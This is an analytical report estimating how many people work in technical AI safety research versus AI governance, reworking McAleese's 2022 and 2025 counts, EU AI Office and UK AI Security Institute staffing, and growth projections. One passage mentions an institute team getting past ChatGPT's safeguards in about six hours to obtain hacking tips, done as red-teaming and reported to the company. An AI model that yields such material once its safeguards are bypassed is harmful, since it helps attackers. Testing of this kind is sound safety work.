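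Those ten fit almost any definition of AI governance, and McAleese would probably have counted them if they had worked at a non-profit. Counting most of the others would be harder to justify, because building a country's AI industry is a different job from reducing AI's risks. The answer doesn't divide the 200 between the directorate and the institute, so it doesn't give a figure for the missing policy staff. In an earlier answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the department reported 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the institute. A count sorted by employer would class all 14 as governance staff.

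Reorganisations also make departmental figures hard to use. The government's *AI Security Institute* page lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Someone adding up AI staff by department could count the institute's 250 people twice or miss them.

McAleese's figure of 10 people at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is his own estimate, not an official staff count. An error in it would probably matter less than one in his figures for London or Brussels. If he had missed half of the centre's governance staff, for example, the correction would add 2% to his non-technical total.

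### How many of the EU's regulators to count

The European AI Office has grown steadily but often more slowly than planned. Euronews (2025) reported in May 2025 that the office had 100 positions and would have 140 by the end of the year. Transformer later reported a total of more than 125, with plans to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, for a total of at least 160. In the first half of 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff.

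Transformer blamed pay that was low by AI companies' standards, hiring that takes months, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. At least two people had left for the British institute that year. A count based on announced posts would therefore have been too high, and one based on old staff lists could double-count people who had moved from Brussels to London.

The number is rising again. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The same month, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, subject to the budget. The two figures may include some of the same posts. The office would have roughly 180 people if they overlap completely, and nearly 220 if they do not overlap at all.

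Most of these people enforce a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, sets rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and requires companies to label AI-generated images. McNeil gives sexually explicit material and fake photos as examples of what the new team will look for. An official who investigates an unlabelled deepfake works on AI governance by any ordinary definition, but both Hilton's rules and those McAleese used in 2022 would exclude that official.

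The part of the law closest to those rules covers "systemic risks" from general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to McNeil, these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber attacks, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. So even the officials who work on the most powerful models spend some of their time on problems that most AI safety counts leave out.

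When the Commission proposed expanding the office's powers in November 2025, it estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents, 15 of them moved from existing jobs and 38 new. The office would supervise AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Some of this could bear on severe risks, but the new posts are mainly for broader work, much of it closer to consumer protection. A later count that included all 38 would show growth in governance staff, though perhaps few of them would work on the risks the earlier counts covered.

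Job titles alone don't show what each person works on. In its 2026 advertisement, the office seeks technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, mainly for two of its six units, AI Safety and AI Regulation and Compliance. The technology specialists could be experts in interpretability or loss of control, and some will run model evaluations. Transformer reports that the office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, so about half of McAleese's 50 could plausibly belong on the technical side.

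The table shows how McAleese's non-technical total of 489 changes depending on who is included, with his other rows unchanged. It uses the 2025 staff figures, which are closest in time to his count, except for the size of the safety unit, which comes from Virkkunen's 2026 answer.

| Whom to count | AI Office | UK institute, non-technical | Non-technical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at either body | 0 | 0 | 414 |
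| Nobody at the AI Office | 0 | 25 | 439 |
| Only the AI Office's safety unit | 40 | 25 | 479 |
| McAleese's estimates | 50 | 25 | 489 |
| Everyone at the AI Office | 125 | 25 | 564 |
| Everyone at the AI Office and all non-technical staff at the UK institute | 125 | 160 | 699 |

Leaving the AI Office out of the count entirely is hard to defend, because it can demand information from the companies that build the most powerful models, evaluate those models and impose fines. Few people in AI governance have more direct influence over those companies. But counting everyone there would include units that mostly promote the use of AI. It would also be inconsistent to count all the office's staff and leave out the national authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act in the EU's 27 member states.

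McAleese's figure of 50 is a sensible compromise, but including part of the compliance unit could justify a higher number. In an article republished by European Business Review, a member of the European Parliament asked for more than 200 staff in the safety and compliance units alone, and said that governing the most advanced models would need most of the capacity. He evidently thought both units mattered for those models. The Commission's general staff total does not list the compliance unit separately, so it is unclear how far above 50 a reasonable estimate could go.

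### Academics who choose the label

McAleese cited the rise in Google Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, as evidence that the field had grown. Some of that rise must reflect new jobs, but the number of profiles could increase a lot without anyone being hired.

A Google Scholar profile lists the owner's research interests, which the owner types in. Nobody checks them against a job description, and adding a new one takes a few seconds. For people already in the field, the number of labelled profiles is roughly:

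labelled profiles = people in the field × share with a profile × share who use the label

The number of profiles grew nearly sevenfold between the two counts, but the profiles alone can't show how much of that increase came from growth in the field and how much from the label becoming more popular. If the field tripled and the share of people with a profile stayed the same, the share using the label would have to slightly more than double, for example from 30% to 67%. If the field only doubled, the share using the label would have to more than triple.

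The label probably became more popular. McAleese made his first count two months before the release of ChatGPT, and the EU adopted the AI Act between the two counts. A law professor who had worked on data protection or "AI ethics" for ten years could have added "AI governance" to their profile in 2024 to describe much the same research, without adding a person to the field. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 post said that social science now had a gigantic literature on AI governance, including policies to prevent extinction. At least some of the new profiles therefore probably belong to people whom a count of AI safety organisations would miss.

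The label also misses many lobbyists, campaigners, paralegals and civil servants, because they seldom publish academic papers and few need a Google Scholar profile. People who leave governance for another field may never remove the label, so the count is slow to fall even if jobs disappear.

In 2022, about half of the 76 non-technical people McAleese had listed at named organisations used the label. That proportion suggests that more than 50 of the 300 profiles belong to people outside his table, but the true number is probably higher.

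McAleese's 2025 table has many more campaigners and officials than the earlier one, which mostly covered researchers. Without the 185 people at government bodies and advocacy groups, half of the remainder is about 150, which leaves another 150 or more profiles of people he did not count. He could check how many of them work on catastrophic risks by looking up their employers and recent papers.

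## How fast each side has grown since 2022

McAleese's count of technical staff grew by about 30% a year between September 2022 and September 2025, and his count of non-technical staff grew by about 78% a year. His published rates are much lower, at 21% and roughly 30%, because they cover the years since 2010 and rely on estimates of each organisation's past size. Neither pair of figures measures hiring alone. Technical staff probably grew by 21% to 33% a year and non-technical staff by 34% to 68%, after allowing for organisations he overlooked in 2022.

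### From one count to the next

The annual growth rate between two counts is:

annual growth = (later total ÷ earlier total)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Technical research grew from 277 to 604, a factor of 2.18, over three years. The cube root of 2.18 is about 1.30, so the annual growth rate is about 30%. The table gives the rates for other starting and finishing figures.

| Starting figures (technical, non-technical) | Finishing figures | Technical growth per year | Non-technical growth per year |
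|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 tables (277, 86) | revised 2025 post (604, 489) | 30% | 78% |
| McAleese's 2022 tables (277, 86) | first 2025 version (620, 489) | 31% | 78% |
| McAleese's rounded figures (300, 100) | rounded 2025 figures (600, 500) | 26% | 71% |
| Hilton's average, December 2022 (312, 107) | revised 2025 post (604, 489) | 27% | 74% |
| Hilton's AI Watch input (196, 151) | revised 2025 post (604, 489) | 51% | 53% |

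In the last row, the two sides grew at almost the same pace. That row relies on AI Watch, whose data were poor in 2022, but it matches the 2025 count better than McAleese's own earlier tables do in two ways. AI Watch includes policy advocates, whom McAleese mostly left out in 2022 but included in 2025. It also covers researchers without an employer poorly, and the 2025 tables include almost none of them. However, Hilton's interval for governance staff is wide, so their number could have grown by anywhere from 12% a year (starting from 359) to nearly 130% (starting from 51).

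### What the 2022 model assumed

McAleese had no earlier counts of his own in 2022, so he estimated past numbers by assuming that each organisation had grown by the same number of researchers every year since its founding. For example, he dated DeepMind to 2012 and estimated that it had 20 safety researchers in 2022, which implies about 10 in 2017. He then added up the researchers across organisations for each year and fitted an exponential curve, which rose by 28% a year from 2000. The number of organisations rose by only 14% a year.

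The model would have spread DeepMind's 20 hires over ten years even if DeepMind had hired them all in 2021, so the 28% does not measure actual hiring.

In early 2024 McAleese took the 28% growth rate he had derived from technical organisations only, applied it to the whole field, including governance, and got about 580 people. He suspected that safety work in universities was growing faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism, in which case the true number could be much higher.

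The old model forecast 484 technical staff for 2025. McAleese first compared this with a count of 620, an error of 22%, and then with the revised count of 604, an error of 20%. Most of the error came from the model's low starting point. At 28% growth a year, a forecast of 484 implies about 230 people in 2022, well below the 277 in his final table. The model used an earlier list that left out several groups he added later. That list also counted 50 people from the Alignment Forum, where the final table has 80 in "Other". Starting from 277, the same growth rate gives 581, which is within 4% of the revised count.

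The 604 includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he had missed, so his forecast may be less accurate than it looks. His longer forecasts are also inconsistent. In one part of the 2022 post, he forecasts growth from about 200 researchers to 1,000 by 2028, or close to 28% a year. In the conclusion, he forecasts growth from 300 to 1,000 by 2030, or only 16% a year.

### How the 2025 model hides hiring

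*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses each organisation's current headcount for every year, so the total changes only when an organisation opens or closes. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic from 2021 onwards, although its author counted 15 there in 2022. The growth rate therefore leaves out the 25 people Anthropic apparently hired after that count.

This also explains why the number of organisations grew faster than the number of people in the 2025 model, at 24% a year compared with 21%. In the 2022 model, the number of people grew twice as fast as the number of organisations because each organisation kept expanding. Newer organisations are also a little smaller, averaging about eight people at those dated 2023 or later and ten at older ones, so each new one adds proportionally less to the headcount.

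The 21% is also an average for 2010 to 2025, so it is a poor measure of growth since 2022. McAleese's tables list founding and closing dates, so adding up the rows for organizations open in a given year produces the total that his method implies for that year.

| Year | Technical staff | Growth | Non-technical staff | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 386 | – | 294 | – |
| 2023 | 522 | 35% | 382 | 30% |
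| 2024 | 580 | 11% | 478 | 25% |
| September 2025 | 604 | 4% | 489 | 2% |

By this method, technical staff grew by 16% a year and non-technical staff by 18% over the three years since 2022. A direct comparison of McAleese's two counts instead shows non-technical staff growing more than twice as fast as technical staff. The method gives an estimate of 294 non-technical people in 2022, whereas McAleese counted 86.

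The slowdown in the last two rows is probably not real either. One reader thought the technical curves seemed to level off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the figures were missing organisations that would start later in the year. New groups also take time to appear in web searches, and in this model growth at older groups can't make up the difference.

Another reader thought the modelled figure for 2015, 56 people, was too high. He remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and blamed the assumption of constant size. Starting from 56 people implies growth of 27% a year to 2025, and starting from 30 implies 35%.

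A third reader compared the 21% growth rate for safety with that of AI capabilities work, which he estimated at 30% to 40% a year, partly because OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. He concluded that safety was growing more slowly. But OpenAI's figures include people it hired after it was founded, and McAleese's model leaves such people out. The 30% growth between McAleese's two counts is the fairer comparison, and it is at the bottom of the reader's range.

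### Where the 30% for non-technical work comes from

McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data and noted that growth seemed to speed up around 2023. McAleese gave no percentage in the first version of the post, but in the revised version used the linear models to put growth at "approximately 30%" a year in both organisations and staff.

A straight line through the yearly totals implied by his table adds about 33 people a year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises. Adding 33 people would have been growth of 67% in 2014, when the total was 49, but 7% in 2024, when it was 478.

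McAleese doesn't explain how he got 30%, but it matches the compound annual growth his table implies, from 10 people in 2010 to 489 in 2025. The 10 people in 2010 are all in DeepMind's row, and only because the model applies DeepMind's present governance headcount to every year since its founding. Starting in 2014 instead lowers the rate to 23%.

The line also fits worst in the years since 2022. The table implies 88 new non-technical staff in 2023 and 96 in 2024, nearly three times the increase shown by the line. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to growth over this period.

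### Separating hiring from a longer list

Comparing the two counts row by row can show how much of the rise comes from organisations that McAleese hadn't listed before.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| Net change at organisations he named in 2022 | +26 | +90 |
| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | +238 | +195 |
| Organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on that list | +143 | +128 |
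| Loss of the "Other" row | −80 | −10 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

Organisations that didn't exist in 2022 account for nearly three quarters of the increase in technical staff and almost half of the increase in non-technical staff. Five of them account for 144 of the 238 new technical staff: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the interpretability group Transluce. Government and government-backed bodies account for 100 of the 195 new non-technical staff. This is the clearest real change in the data, since the 2022 list had no government bodies, though some of the officials may previously have worked on AI policy in other departments.

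A few of the new rows are for organisations that already existed. MIRI, for example, switched from research to advocacy, which took 10 people off the technical side and added five to the non-technical side.

The older technical groups grew by only 26 people overall. Four groups with 30 people closed or dropped off the list, while the other 17 grew from 167 people to 223. Apart Research and Anthropic together gained 51, while CHAI's count fell by 15, probably because McAleese counted it differently. These figures almost certainly understate growth at the AI companies, since he has OpenAI shrinking from 20 to 15.

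The gain of 90 at the older non-technical organisations is uncertain. The Centre for the Governance of AI gained 30 people, and Green-Lowe's similar figure suggests that much of that increase is real. But the Leverhulme Centre's count rose from 4 to 25 and CSET's from 10 to 20, and readers had disputed both figures. If the Leverhulme Centre had six people and CSET had stayed at 10, the total gain would be 61.

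Growth is harder to measure at organisations missing from the 2022 list, because they have no individual counts for that year. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which had 20 people in 2025, and The Future Society, which had 18. Some of the technical staff, such as people at MATS, were probably included in the 2022 list's "Other" row.

There are two simple ways to make the 2022 and 2025 counts comparable, both of which leave out the "Other" rows. If the organisations missing from the 2022 count are also left out of 2025, technical staff grow from 197 to 461, or 33% a year, and non-technical staff from 76 to 361, or 68% a year. If they are instead added to 2022 at their 2025 size, technical staff grow from 340 to 604, or 21% a year, and non-technical staff from 204 to 489, or 34% a year.

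The true rates are probably somewhere in between. Removing the missing organisations means assuming that they grew as fast as all the others, which is too fast for older groups because the others include organisations that started from nothing. Adding them at their 2025 size means assuming that they hired nobody in three years. Over the whole period, technical staff therefore multiplied by roughly 1.8 to 2.3, and non-technical staff by 2.4 to 4.8.

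Non-technical work grew faster under either assumption, and the new government bodies don't fully explain the difference. Excluding them and the UK institute's technical staff, growth was 18% to 28% for technical work and 24% to 51% for non-technical work. The result still depends on who McAleese counted as non-technical, a definition that had broadened by 2025.

The measured growth rate also depends on how thorough each search was. McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising, partly because he keeps finding organisations that had existed for some time. The growth rate is still correct if he misses the same share of the field every time, but if he searched more thoroughly in 2025, part of the apparent growth comes from better searching. Among organisations that already existed in 2022, those his first list did not name had about two fifths of the technical staff in 2025 and a slightly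 higher share of the non-technical staff. The longer list therefore inflates the growth of both sides by similar amounts, except that the technical count also lost the 80 people in "Other".

### Evidence since September 2025

No newer count of the whole field seems to exist. In March 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay comparing AI safety with projects such as the Apollo programme, still called McAleese's 2025 post the best individual source on the number of dedicated researchers. The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate, which would mean at least 42% a year by McAleese's model for technical staff, or about 60% by his two counts.

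A review of hiring in AI safety, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, relied on an even older figure, the 2023 estimate from 80,000 Hours. This was the latest good estimate its author had found, and the author wanted somebody to publish a reliable headcount for 2026. In June 2026 a commenter on *PSA: Almost Nobody Is Working on Alignment* guessed that a few hundred people did direct alignment work. That group is narrower than the one McAleese counted in his technical total, so the guess can't be used to measure growth.

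According to official figures, technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute and total staff at the European AI Office have each grown by a little over 10% since 2025. The European office was recruiting again in summer 2026, so its growth for the full year could be much higher.

The most direct estimate for technical research comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), he wrote that the number of researchers deployed was growing by only 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year from would-be fellows and 120% from would-be mentors. The mentor figure was 50% in an earlier version of the post, so the application figures are shaky, but the 25% for researchers was the same in both. Kidd doesn't explain how he got that number or whether it covers the whole field. If it does, McAleese's 604 would have grown to about 755 by September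 2026.

Kidd wanted the field to grow at least tenfold in eight years, which requires about 33% growth a year. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

The spring 2026 review suggests that there is no shortage of people trying to enter the field. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of technical staff McAleese had counted. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. At the same rate, at least 1,600 of the 2026 fellows would join in one year, whereas growth of 25% would add about 150 people.

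The number of fellows overstates how many people join the field, because some take more than one fellowship and many are students who go back to their degrees. MATS is also unusually prestigious, and the review's author doubted that other programmes did as well. But even if only a fifth of the fellows found safety jobs, 400 to 500 people would join, so either the field is growing much faster than 25% or many of them work for employers missing from McAleese's list. Kidd mentioned about 150 organisations promoting AI safety, roughly 40 more than McAleese had listed two months earlier.

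A shortage of supervisors is one reason to think that many fellows don't get jobs. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. The interviewees said there were too few senior researchers to train newcomers, so organisations mainly hired people who could work with little supervision. Some larger employers had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

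It is also unclear whether all the new entrants count as safety researchers. A commenter on Kidd's post claimed that half of recent MATS participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong, but agreed that participants now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. McAleese's 2022 definition covered only work meant to reduce existential risk, so a researcher who joins a safety team because the machine learning is interesting might not count, even if they do the same work.

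There is less evidence on governance. The review found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that they produce several hundred graduates a year, about one for every person in McAleese's non-technical total. The technical programmes produce three or four graduates for every existing technical researcher. If both groups of graduates were equally likely to find jobs, technical research would now be growing faster than governance, but governance is, by the review's own account, its least certain part.

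The number of grantmakers, whom McAleese counts as non-technical, has grown quickly from a small base. According to the review, the foundation Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, so doubling their number would raise McAleese's non-technical total by at most about 12%.

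## Whether governance staff came to outnumber technical researchers

No published count that covers both groups shows more governance staff than technical researchers. McAleese's tables had 3.2 technical people for every non-technical one in 2022 and 1.27 in September 2025, or 1.21 after he revised the post. Governance staff may have become the larger group during 2026, but nobody seems to have published a full count since McAleese's, and the newer estimates that Todd mentioned are still private.

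Technical researchers outnumbered non-technical staff by a small margin in 2025. The rows of the revised technical table add up to 604 people and those of the printed non-technical table to 489, a difference of 115. Some reasonable changes to the definitions would erase that lead, and others would more than double the ratio of technical to non-technical staff.

### The ratio since 2022

| Date | Count | Technical | Non-technical or governance | Ratio |
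|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | McAleese | 277 | 86 | 3.2 |
| December 2022 | Hilton, average of three inputs | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |
| December 2022 | Hilton's AI Watch input alone | 196 | 151 | 1.3 |
| September 2025 | McAleese, first version | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| September 2025 | McAleese, revised post | 604 | 500 | 1.21 |

The fall in the ratio of technical researchers to governance staff from 3.2 to about 1.2 overstates the change, because McAleese's 2025 lists include many organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from his first list. Leaving those organisations out of both years, along with the "Other" rows, gives a fall from 2.6 to 1.28. Adding them to 2022 at their 2025 size gives a fall from 1.7 to 1.24. The 2022 ratio was therefore probably around two to one by his 2025 definitions, and the number of governance staff closed most of the gap in three years.

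A reader of only the 2025 post could easily miss this. Its model of past staff numbers implies a ratio of 1.31 in 2022, so by that method the ratio has hardly changed since. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought governance was growing more slowly than technical work, including in the last three years. The commenter may have been comparing the straight line McAleese fitted to the non-technical data with the exponential curve he fitted to the technical data, but the underlying totals show non-technical staff growing slightly faster.

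### Recalculating the 2025 ratio

The table below makes one change at a time. Every row after the second starts from 604 technical and 489 non-technical staff.

| Change | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, with Apart Research listed twice | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| Duplicate removed | 604 | 489 | 1.24 |
| Leverhulme Centre cut to a quarter | 604 | 470 | 1.29 |
| Forecasters, funders and others outside governance removed | 604 | 441 | 1.37 |
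| Leverhulme, CSET, Ada Lovelace and AI Now removed | 604 | 414 | 1.46 |
| Only governance research kept | 604 | 210 | 2.9 |
| "Other" rows of 2022 restored on both sides | 684 | 499 | 1.37 |
| Company technical rows replaced by Olson's 373 | 892 | 489 | 1.82 |
| Company technical rows replaced by half of the 373 | about 705 | 489 | 1.44 |
| Ten policy staff each added for Anthropic and xAI | 604 | 509 | 1.19 |
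| American policy groups at Green-Lowe's size | 604 | about 600 | 1.0 |
| All staff of the European AI Office and the UK institute | 644 | 699 | 0.92 |
| All evaluation groups moved to governance | 504 | 589 | 0.86 |

Only the last two changes put governance ahead, and Green-Lowe's figure for American groups makes the two sides equal. Removing the duplicate and adding company policy teams also lower the ratio slightly. The missing policy teams would need 115 people to close the gap by themselves.

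The other changes raise the ratio. The 441 figure best fits the question of whether *governance* staff outnumber technical researchers, because it excludes people such as grantmakers and Epoch AI's forecasters. The 210 figure also excludes lobbyists and officials, so it fits a narrower question.

McAleese gave no ranges in 2025, but the two sides would be equal if he had overcounted technical people and undercounted non-technical people by about 10% each. If his 2025 totals are as uncertain, in percentage terms, as his 2022 totals, and the errors are independent, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the non-technical side was already larger. That calculation covers only errors in estimating staff numbers, not disagreements about whom to include, which matter more.

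### Where more governance staff could be

The ratio of 0.92 comes from counting all the staff that Transformer reported at two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

That ratio treats the two sides unequally, though. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's staff include administrative assistants and economists. The article in European Business Review complained that the office's staff were spread across the AI Act and other tasks, such as international coordination and "AI for societal good". McAleese tried to leave out people with unrelated jobs at other broad organisations, so a fair comparison would also leave out AI Office staff with unrelated jobs.

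The result also depends on the roughly 160 non-technical staff at the AI Security Institute in London. Counting everyone at the AI Office but keeping McAleese's figures for the institute still leaves technical staff ahead of non-technical staff, 604 to 564. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives it roughly 100 employees in all, which would leave hardly any non-technical staff, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

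Policy staff who don't describe their work as AI safety are a better reason to think governance staff matched or outnumbered technical researchers. Green-Lowe's American count probably includes many people McAleese missed, and it is enough to bring governance staff to about 600, level with technical researchers. It leaves out government employees, so any uncounted officials in London and Brussels would add to that total. Adding just 55 policy and strategy staff at the UK institute would bring it to about 655.

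The last row of the table moves people between categories without adding any. McAleese's tables list 100 technical staff across METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, all in evaluations. Green-Lowe classed Apollo as governance. The UK institute is particularly hard to classify because its research areas include making society more resilient to AI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI.

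Most of what evaluators do is technical, however. The Star describes a team at the institute that took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the companies so they can fix the problems. An engineer who did the same job at OpenAI would count as a technical researcher, so counting all 100 as governance staff is the least convincing way to reach a governance majority.

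Governance staff would outnumber technical researchers if governance were defined much more widely. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of American job advertisements, defines AI governance as the organisational and policy structures that oversee AI systems and manage their risks. It finds that employers often add these duties to existing privacy jobs and also advertise dedicated AI governance posts. A hospital lawyer who checks whether a diagnostic tool handles patient data legally would fit the definition. If 605 companies had one such employee each, those employees would outnumber McAleese's technical researchers.

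There are almost certainly more than 605. The paper cites a survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in which 68% of companies reported more demand for people skilled in AI governance and data ethics. But few of these people work on catastrophic risks. A definition that includes them should also include the engineers who make ordinary AI products reliable and filter what chatbots write, and nobody has counted either group.

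### Who is missing from the technical side

The largest gap in the technical total is probably at the AI companies. Replacing the 85 technical researchers McAleese listed there with Olson's whole tally of 373 raises the ratio to 1.82. That figure is too high, since the tally may include the content moderators and policy staff Mentat mentioned. Even if only half of the 373 do technical safety research, the ratio is 1.44.

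Counting academics could add even more people. The academic input to Hilton's estimate has about 350 more technical workers than the average of his other two inputs. If those 350 are academics whom McAleese would have missed, adding them to his 2025 count gives 954 technical researchers and a ratio of 1.95. Governance academics are missing too. The ratio falls to 1.49 if 150 of them are added, which is roughly the number of unlisted people on Google Scholar who use the "AI governance" label.

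One reader thought McAleese's count of technical researchers might be too low by 50% to 100%. If he undercounted governance staff by the same proportion, the ratio of technical researchers to governance staff would still be 1.24. It would be higher only if he missed proportionally more technical researchers.

Correcting both sides at once gives about 754 technical researchers and about 656 non-technical staff, a ratio of 1.15 to 1. The technical total uses 90 people for the UK institute, 18 for CHAI and half of Olson's tally for the companies. The non-technical total uses Green-Lowe's American figure, a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's staff, half of the UK institute's other staff and an additional 20 policy staff at Anthropic and xAI.

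This lead depends mainly on how many of the companies' 373 safety staff are technical safety researchers. If the share is a quarter instead of half, the technical total falls to about 660, which is practically equal to the governance total. A breakdown of those staff by job would therefore help answer the question more than further corrections to the counts for small non-profits. Including the 350 technical and 150 governance academics would keep technical research ahead in both cases, but the 350 is a guess about a tiny share of a very large field.

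### When the lines would cross

McAleese's two counts imply annual growth of 31% for technical staff and 78% for non-technical staff, using the first version of the 2025 post. If both rates continued, the time until the two sides were equal would be:

years until crossing = ln(T ÷ N) ÷ ln((1 + n) ÷ (1 + t))

T and N are the technical and non-technical totals, t and n are their growth rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 620 technical and 489 non-technical staff, the result is 0.77 years, or a little over nine months. Counting from September 2025, the two totals become equal in June 2026, at about 760 people each.

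That date has passed, but its passing is not evidence that governance staff now outnumber technical researchers. The table shows how much the date changes under other measures of growth. All rows except the first start from 604 and 489.

| Growth assumed | Technical | Non-technical | Lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 count to his first 2025 version | 31% | 78% | June 2026 |
| Organisations missing in 2022 left out of both years | 33% | 68% | August 2026 |
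| The same organisations added to 2022 at their 2025 size | 21% | 34% | autumn 2027 |
| McAleese's published rates | 21% | 30% | summer 2028 |
| McAleese's average yearly increase, in people | 109 | 134 | spring 2030 |
| Hilton's AI Watch input to McAleese's revised count | 51% | 53% | 2037 or later |

The earliest date is unreliable mainly because McAleese's non-technical category was wider in 2025 than in 2022. Widening a definition raises the count once, but the projection applies the same percentage increase every year. At 78% growth a year, the non-technical side would have about 8,700 people by September 2030.

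New government bodies cause a similar problem, even though they are a real change. The European AI Office added 50 people to McAleese's count when it first appeared there, but that was a one-time increase.

The non-technical side would have needed about 275 more people in nine months to reach 760 by June 2026. It grew by an average of 134 people a year between the two counts, and part of that growth came from the wider definition.

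The technical side was growing too. If it grew by 25%, the rate Ryan Kidd of MATS gave for researchers, it had about 755 people by September 2026. To match that, governance would have needed to add 266 people in that year, an increase of 54%. The AI Office had gained about 15 people by the first half of 2026 and was adding 38 more that summer. Even if all of them work on severe risks, they are only a fifth of the 266. The rest would have to come from other governments, think tanks, advocacy groups, funders and company policy teams.
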